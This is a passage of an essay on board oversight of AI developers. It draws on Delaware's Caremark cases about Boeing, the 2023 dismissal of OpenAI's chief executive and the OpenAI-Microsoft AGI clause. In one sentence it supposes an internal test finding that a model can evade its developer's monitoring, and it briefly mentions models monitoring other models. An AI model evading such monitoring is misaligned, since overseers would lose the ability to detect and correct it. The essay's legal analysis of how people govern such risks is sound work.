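|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussion at every meeting |
| Staff concerns | No channel to the board | Confidential reporting schemes, with updates to directors |
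| News of serious incidents | No required reports | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Court's decision | Claims could proceed | Claims dismissed |

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. Nobody on the repair job that day had experience with door plugs, and the workers closed the panel without an inspection or a record of what they had removed. An FAA audit after the accident identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules.

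Shareholders sued again. They filled 95 pages with examples of board reports they considered red flags, covering inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, lost tools and other problems. On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed the case. She accepted the defendants' remark that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Some of the reports concerned ordinary business difficulties, and others had no connection with the missing bolts. She called many of the reports yellow flags, because management had described each problem and what it was doing about it.

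One of those problems was stamping, in which employees certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Reports to the directors showed that improper stamping had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn viewed this as a continuing risk that managers were working on and that directors had no legal duty to take over.

One accident with no deaths cannot show that the new committee achieved little, especially since the crashes had a different cause. The two rulings show that courts give little weight to results. Boeing's directors lost the first ruling, when they had no system for hearing about safety. They won the second when they had a thorough system, even though a known problem had persisted for three years.

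### Business risk and reliance on experts

Two other parts of Delaware law protect directors who have to choose between experts. One is the business judgement rule, under which judges defer to loyal and careful directors. The Court of Chancery applied it to risk in *Citigroup* (2009). The bank had lost billions on assets tied to subprime mortgages, and shareholders argued that the directors had ignored red flags, including public warnings by economists about a housing bubble. The court dismissed the oversight claims. It distinguished oversight of legal compliance from oversight of business risk, which companies take on deliberately to make money. A judge who knows how a risk turned out can hardly tell whether it was reasonable when the directors took it.

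*Citigroup* is closer to the problem of AI than the MAX case is. The facts about the mortgage market were largely public, but economists drew different conclusions from them. The court did not hold the directors liable for believing the wrong forecasts. Zurn quotes a later ruling that no Delaware case had imposed liability only for a failure to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine doing so in an extreme case. She also treats Boeing's production targets as business decisions, despite the shareholders' claim that the company could not meet them safely.

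The other protection is section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets directors rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*). Directors may also rely on outside advisers if they reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise and if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. The statute explicitly covers employees, so directors do not automatically lose the protection because an adviser receives a salary or holds shares.

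In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for plaintiffs to defeat this defence. They can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, that they had no reason to think the expert competent in the subject, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. The list does not include showing that the expert's advice was wrong. Section 141(e) would have helped Boeing's directors less in the first case, because the complaint was that they had never arranged to receive safety reports on which they could rely.

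Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that this defence should extend even to directors with a personal interest in a decision, if they reasonably relied on expert advice in good faith. The law is meant to encourage directors to consult people who know more than they do, and directors have less reason to do so if the advice won't protect them. This argument is weaker when the expert shares the directors' interest, because both may then prefer the same answer.

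### The test applied to an AI developer

A court would probably treat model safety as mission critical for a frontier AI developer incorporated in Delaware, since AI is its main product, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. The board should therefore have a committee or a regular agenda item for the subject, a schedule of reports from management and a way for worried employees to reach directors. It should also keep good minutes. Shareholders can obtain board records before they sue, as they did in both Boeing cases, and if the minutes never mention a subject, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it.

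These requirements would have changed a good deal at Boeing in 2018. They would also help an AI company, because its board can't act on a researcher's warning it never hears. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) says that Delaware's oversight doctrine has always been "structured around information". But the law gives directors almost no guidance on deciding what to do once they have that information.

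The board whose two advisers put the chance of severe failure at 0.1% and 10% might question both, record its reasons and approve the release on the advice of the company's head of research. If the model then causes a disaster, the directors can say that they had a reporting system, considered the warning and relied on an officer's advice within that officer's field. A court would probably dismiss a claim against them. It would probably also dismiss a claim from investors who lost money because the board delayed the release instead. The law protects both decisions, so it cannot help the directors choose between them.

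The result might be different if the warning counted as a red flag, but Delaware judges have not described red flags consistently. In one formulation that Zurn quotes, the warning must show that the company was "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". In another, it must reveal obvious and material violations of law. An internal test finding that a model can evade the company's monitoring might be a red flag under the first formulation, but it would be one under the second only if some law forbade releasing the model. Until recently few laws imposed any such restriction, although some states have begun to pass statutes for large developers.

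Even under the first formulation, a report that describes the fault and a plan to fix it looks much like Boeing's reports on stamping. A safety team could tell directors every year that a problem had not improved, and the directors would probably not be liable as long as management was still working on it.

Directors owe this duty to the company, so a Caremark claim recovers only the company's losses. People outside the company get nothing from it, and shareholders have little to claim if a harm costs the developer little. The crashes cost Boeing so much that its shareholders' interests were fairly close to its passengers'. An AI developer's shareholders may have less reason to care about harm to people who never used its system, especially if nobody can trace that harm to one company.

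### Lawyers and scholars on AI oversight

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), so lawyers and scholars have had to argue from older cases. Most of them are concerned with companies that use AI. Such companies are common, and Thompson and colleagues report that nearly 75% of companies in the S&P 500 now list AI as a material risk.

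Some commentators expect the duty to grow. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on a blog about directors' liability, presents Delaware law as filling the gap left by the lack of a general AI statute. On this view, the duty of oversight applies once a company uses AI to manage its material risks. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that a patchwork of controls run by operational staff is not enough and that the board needs a view of the whole enterprise. The firm also points out that securities rules set minimum requirements for directors in areas such as auditing, whereas AI regulation is fragmented. Without such a minimum, a board has more freedom but less assurance that a court will find its oversight system adequate.

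Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, think the doctrine may extend to AI as courts have extended it to other technology. They cite a 2021 case about a data breach at Marriott's Starwood hotels, in which the court wrote that governance must evolve with cybersecurity risks, though Marriott's directors won. When a company uses AI to watch for problems, they write, directors need not understand the algorithm, but they should know what it looks for and how the company chose it, and they must not ignore evidence that it is missing things. That advice suits an AI developer that uses one model to monitor another, provided people can get such evidence without relying on the monitoring model.

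Others stress that the duty remains narrow. Matera (2026) says in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that liability still requires bad faith. Yehonatan Shiman's *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, listed for September 2026 on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, opens with an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers. The claim went to trial in July 2025, almost thirty years after the original Caremark case, and was perhaps the first Caremark claim against a public company's director to get that far. The parties settled on the second day of trial.

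The August ruling on Boeing strengthened this side. The common reading is in the title of a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance commentary, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) advise boards to have clear committee mandates, channels for escalating problems and detailed records of follow-up, partly because these help to defeat lawsuits. These measures do help with lawsuits, but a board that adopts them mainly for that reason may collect many reports without learning much from them.

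The cautious side describes current law more accurately, since both Boeing opinions fit its account. The first opinion was based on an absence of oversight that no serious AI developer is likely to repeat. There is also a good argument for keeping the duty narrow. If judges punished directors for trusting the wrong forecast, boards might avoid asking for forecasts or approve only what every adviser supported, and neither habit would help a company facing a dispute among experts.

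### What Boeing's directors could have known

Boeing's directors could have learned about the MAX's danger from people outside the company. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. They could make this estimate because they had records of earlier failures, a count of the aircraft in service and an agreed method for combining the two. Airlines and pilots' unions had their own experience of the plane, and foreign regulators could ground it without Boeing's consent, as several did after the second crash.

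None of this grounded the MAX after the first crash, partly because the FAA had relied on Boeing for information about the design. Still, a director who doubted management's account of the MAX could have hired a retired aeronautical engineer to read the FAA's files. A director of an AI company has no certification files and would first have to persuade management to give an outside adviser access.

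## OpenAI, 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. Unlike Boeing's directors, who went on believing management after the first 737 MAX crash, OpenAI's directors acted on their distrust, and they had more legal freedom than Boeing's board. Much of the evidence about what OpenAI's directors knew comes from a 2026 trial, *Musk v. Altman*, in which several of them testified.

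### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors, chiefly Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board kept control. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (2023) states that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit company, that investors' earnings were capped, and that each director had a fiduciary duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of safe AGI that benefits people broadly.

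The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Investors and employees had no vote. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but it had no seat on the board.

Three directors left during 2023, leaving six by November. Half of them worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a leading researcher in deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre. The three outside directors knew the industry but did not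 build frontier models, so on technical questions they had to rely on Sutskever or on the executives they were supposed to oversee.

McCauley had joined the board in 2018. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reports that she was "cautiously optimistic" at first because she thought the structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

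### From the memo to the reinstatement

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened when directors left in 2023, and he took his concerns to Toner.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he compiled a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

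On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They told Altman on a video call a few minutes before the decision took effect. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in him. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

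By Saturday, November 18, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman's team, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

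On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

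The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive but not initially as a director, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### What the directors say they were not told

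OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the courtroom. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, also testified that the board had no notice, and said that all its members had complained. Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since she has four children with Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

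OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. A chief executive could reasonably think that a preview did not need the board's approval, but it would have been easy to email the directors about it.

Other complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, a panel, separate from the board of directors, that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on users in India in 2022 without the panel's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. This account comes from journalists' interviews and documents, not sworn testimony. If it is right, Microsoft broke the clearance rule, and the episode counts against Altman only if he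 knew about the test and kept it from the directors.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a later model did not need to go through the panel, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same dispute, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, announced by OpenAI days before the dismissal. The legal opinion at issue was that of Jason Kwon, a senior executive.

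Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misreported the legal advice to her, but it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had lied about the need for one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a sensible view of what a safety review is for, but his answer depended on facts he had been asked to assume.

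Toner had gone further in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had given the board itself inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. But even with accurate information, a director who knew that a model had passed a safety test would have had to ask how much the test was worth. In her testimony, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and she described the panel's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

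Altman did not keep everything from the board. When OpenAI considered a large energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which he and Brockman had invested, they disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis still had doubts about the deal because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale.

McCauley gave the most direct account of what this meant for the board: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The directors were deciding whether they could rely on the person who told them about OpenAI's models, not choosing between rival estimates of what a model could do. Toner testified that there was no single cause, only "a pattern of behavior", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Press reports in November 2023 had suggested that the cause was a warning to the board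 about Q*, a secret project that could reportedly do grade-school mathematics.

### The evidence in the memo

The outside directors needed a source of information other than Altman and found two, Sutskever and Murati, but they were not independent of each other. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and OpenAI's lawyer asked him what he had checked for several of his allegations.

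| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion about the Deployment Safety Board | Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
| The start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Did not speak to Lightcap |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between them |
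| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | Had first-hand knowledge of what Altman told him |

Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the others. In the memo he suggested the directors talk to two more colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He told the lawyer he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

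He also had his own quarrel with Altman, who had reduced his role at the company in October 2023. The directors therefore had a reason to test his claims before acting, though the claims could still have been true.

Murati later confirmed several of the memo's main points under oath. Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) includes a reporter's account of her deposition. A lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman candid and honest with her by the autumn of 2023, and after a very long pause she answered "not always". She also said that he had undermined her and had set other executives against one another. So the directors may well have been right to believe the memo, but in November 2023 they were relying heavily on one executive, and nobody had given the people she accused or quoted a chance to respond.

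OpenAI's directors could not easily cross-examine experts from both sides, as the residents of Cambridge had. Any executive they questioned might have warned Altman, who could then have tried to win over a director or mobilise the staff before the vote.

The directors' two sources also withdrew their support within days. The Verge (2026) reports that Murati publicly supported Altman's return, although she had supplied much of the material behind the memo. She testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". A person can consistently believe that a chief executive is dishonest and that dismissing him in this way would ruin the company. But her support for Altman left the directors without the one witness who could have explained their decision to the staff.

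### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified at the trial that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Under cross-examination he spoke of a breakdown of trust and a "big difference of opinion" between him and the directors. He also denied that he was dishonest. His account and the directors' could both be partly true, since a chief executive may leave a board too badly informed to oversee the company well without meaning to deceive it.

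OpenAI's defence also called Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as a witness. He testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety, though he had joined the board only in August 2024.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

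This finding is good evidence against the theory that the directors had discovered a dangerous model, but weaker evidence that safety played no part in the dismissal. California Insider reports that the directors had mentioned safety protocols among their reasons. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct did not help OpenAI achieve any large aim, including building AGI safely. Directors who cannot trust what an executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem, even if every model released so far has been harmless.

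According to The New Yorker, there was no written report, so nobody outside can check how the lawyers dealt with this. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed that. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the affair was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

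The old board had given the public even less explanation. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and suspected "jealousies". He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. His company had billions of dollars at stake, so he was not impartial, but Sutskever and Murati also criticised the process.

Earlier friction among the directors made suspicions like Nadella's easier to believe. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. Someone who knew only this history could take the dismissal for a factional fight, and the directors published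 nothing to correct that impression.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He claimed the founders had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. He wanted damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His lawyers used Altman's 2023 dismissal, which was not the basis of the claims, to attack Altman's honesty and to suggest that the nonprofit's board was not really in control.

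On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Because the outcome of the case depended on a deadline, the court did not decide whether Altman had lied to the directors, whether they were right to dismiss him or whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped a review. It also did not assess OpenAI's models. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

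The testimony remains the best public evidence about 2023, since the witnesses spoke under oath and lawyers from both sides questioned them, though many witnesses had something to gain or lose. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. These ties make his criticism of Altman more credible, because it could have cost him money, but they are also a reason for some caution about his criticism of the board.

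### Information, process and power

One explanation for the board's defeat is that it knew too little. Toner and McCauley's testimony supports this for the years before the dismissal. As far as the public record shows, the outside directors had no auditor or outside evaluator to tell them whether a release had passed its safety review. Their only sources apart from Altman were a few senior insiders, who could stop helping at any time.

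But a lack of information does not explain why the board reversed its decision. The directors had thought they knew enough to act, and no evidence that cleared Altman seems to have emerged over the next five days. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He testified that he had signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Better information could still have helped by giving the directors verified examples to show Nadella and the staff.

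Others blame the board's lack of skill. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. They gave Microsoft, the company's most important partner, little notice. They chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and replaced her two days later. Sutskever, who worked with the employees every day, had not expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

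The directors' secrecy was partly defensible. They feared that Altman would fight back, and he did. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors also could not easily describe the evidence without exposing Murati. They could have hired an outside law firm before the vote and cited its findings instead of her screenshots, but that would have taken weeks, and each interview would have made a leak more likely.

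The remaining explanation is that the board lacked power in practice. Nobody could legally overrule the directors, but about 97% of the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire their leaders. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of shares to investors that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Some employees had motives other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and might have sided with the board, signed the letter. According to Sarkariforms, she testified that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She later worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Some of the 745 signatories may have shared the old directors' concerns and still thought Altman's return was the least bad outcome, so the letter does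 not show that they all thought he had been honest with the board.

Toner's reasoning also shows a weakness in the nonprofit's strongest legal power. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent. A board with a duty to a mission can legally defend that position, and in an extreme case it might be right. Sutskever could imagine such a case but said this was definitely not one.

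The directors could have closed OpenAI in November 2023, but that would probably not have stopped its work. The researchers could have built the same models at Microsoft, which already had rights to some of the technology, without oversight from a nonprofit board.

Power best explains why the board gave way. Microsoft's lawyers were at work within a day of the dismissal, before the directors had much time to make mistakes in explaining it. The board's poor process probably made its defeat more complete. In the three days between the dismissal and the employees' letter, the directors gave no public example of what Altman had done. It is hard to know whether an example would have divided the staff, since many of the best ones came from Murati, who wanted him back.

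## OpenAI and Microsoft: a board asked to declare AGI

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had the power to decide when OpenAI had built AGI. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, that decision would have ended Microsoft's rights to what might be the most valuable technology OpenAI ever made. For almost seven years, the board's decision on this disputed technical question could have moved billions of dollars from one company to the other. The board never used this power, and the two companies appear to have dropped the arrangement in April 2026.

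### The 2019 contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. To pay for computing power, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, while AGI would stay with the nonprofit. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, this arrangement was meant to keep a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

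The contract became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy on techyes.pages.dev of a post by The Verge, quotes the contract's definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the company's principles.

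A board would have had trouble applying this definition. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all desk work, and desk work makes up 60% of wages but only 40% of hours. The system would be AGI if the directors counted wages but not if they counted hours. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", a phrase that does not appear in the Charter. On that reading, the system would qualify by either measure.

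In November 2023, shortly before Altman's dismissal, VentureBeat reported that the six directors would decide whether to declare AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said it was "unusual" for a board to decide something so operational, though he saw no legal obstacle. He also predicted a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's purpose.

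### What a declaration was worth

By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion. Microsoft also received a reported 20% of OpenAI's revenue and built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models.

Press accounts differ on how much access Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared. Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) states that Microsoft would lose access to the AGI technology. But a source quoted in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said that Microsoft would keep access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Microsoft clearly thought it had something to lose, because it asked OpenAI to remove the clause in 2025, a request OpenAI refused.

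By then the two chief executives also disagreed about the technology. Altman thought OpenAI was close to AGI. Nadella called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the test instead. Each man's opinion suited his company, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations, and Microsoft would keep its rights until then. Both may have been sincere, but neither could have given a director a neutral estimate.

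Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI in bad faith. OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it signed anyway.

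Microsoft could have sued if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. Delaware law protects directors who rely on experts in good faith, but that protection probably would not have settled the case, because Microsoft would have been suing for breach of contract. A judge might have had to decide whether the system was AGI. Microsoft also had leverage outside court, because OpenAI depended on it for computing power and, in 2025, needed its approval to restructure. The events of November 2023 had already shown how hard it was for OpenAI's board to act against Microsoft's wishes.

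### A definition based on profit

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test, "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board could declare it once the company's AI was capable of generating the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that put the total for the earliest investors at about $100 billion. Microsoft's part was $92 billion. Passing this test would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies.

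A profit test has advantages. Accountants already have rules for measuring profit, auditors can check the result, and a company can't easily fake $100 billion of it. Customers' willingness to pay is also some evidence that a system does valuable work.

But the reported clause lost much of this because the AI only had to be *capable* of generating the profits, so the board would have been judging a sales forecast. Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method, which protected it from a sham declaration but also let it delay a genuine one.

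The figure also depended on the returns OpenAI had promised its investors. Under the terms in the memo to Microsoft's board, the return would rise 20% a year from 2025, so four increases would take it from $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the test followed that figure, an AI system would have needed about twice the earning power to qualify, even if it could do the same work as before.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

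The companies compromised in October 2025, when Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring and received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made a declaration matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI.

| | Test for AGI | Who would decide | What Microsoft would lose |
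|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Access to AGI, by most accounts |
| 2023 addition | Can generate the maximum profits owed to investors | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approved | Exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its rights to confidential research methods |
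| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing that is known to depend on AGI |

The research rights would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then. The announcement gave no such date for the revenue share, so large payments still depended on when the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, verification one year earlier would save it $10 billion at the reported rate.

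The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had published no definition, criteria or names of panel members. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, a view that fitted badly with a contract that depended on a single declaration.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition and the process had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

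Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. This is the natural reading of the announcement, although it did not mention AGI, the panel or the rights to research methods. There is no public evidence that the companies formed the panel or that OpenAI asked for one.

The parties replaced a judgement about capability with dates and a sum of money, which either side can check without an expert. But the 2019 clause had a public purpose as well as a commercial one. The nonprofit's board can no longer use it to withhold AGI from Microsoft, which may have access to anything OpenAI builds before the licence expires.

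### What a panel could settle

The panel would have dealt with Microsoft's main fear, because OpenAI could no longer have ended its obligations on its own and would have had to show its evidence to outsiders. The panel could also have helped OpenAI's directors. If it had supported their declaration of AGI, they would have had independent findings to show Nadella and the staff, which the directors in 2023 did not have.

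However, the panel was to review declarations, which only OpenAI could make, so it could catch a premature declaration but not a late one. Nothing in the published terms let the panel open an inquiry itself. OpenAI might have had reasons to wait, such as avoiding regulators' attention or needing Microsoft's goodwill.

Experts would also have needed an agreed definition before they could examine any evidence. If one member counted wages and another counted hours, they could vote differently even if they accepted every test result, because they would disagree about what the contract meant. The companies could have settled this in advance by listing the occupations that counted, how well the AI had to perform in each and how much it could cost to run, much as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its survey.

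Access to the model was another problem. OpenAI might have used the first qualifying system only internally, so the panel would have had to test it on OpenAI's premises or rely on the company's results. OpenAI would have wanted the panel to see the model at its best, with good tools and plenty of computing time, while Microsoft would have wanted to know how it performed in ordinary use. The panel would have needed the right to choose its own tasks and see failed runs as well as successful ones, but the companies never published any rules on this.

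Finally, someone would have had to choose the experts. Suppose 40% of qualified people think a system is AGI. A majority of a three-person panel drawn at random from all qualified people would verify the declaration about 35% of the time, and a second panel could easily reverse the result. If each company picked one member and those two picked the third, the third would probably decide the case. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave few qualified candidates.

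The Cambridge residents could recommend conditions for the work without settling the scientific dispute, but OpenAI's panel would apparently have had to answer yes or no. A contract that reduced Microsoft's rights in steps as AI improved would have made any single vote less important, but it would also have created more points for the parties to dispute.

### Benchmarks and other simple triggers

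Companies can avoid some of these problems by choosing a trigger that is easier to measure. Under the October 2025 agreement, for example, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Engineers can count the computation used in training without agreeing on what intelligence is. But a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

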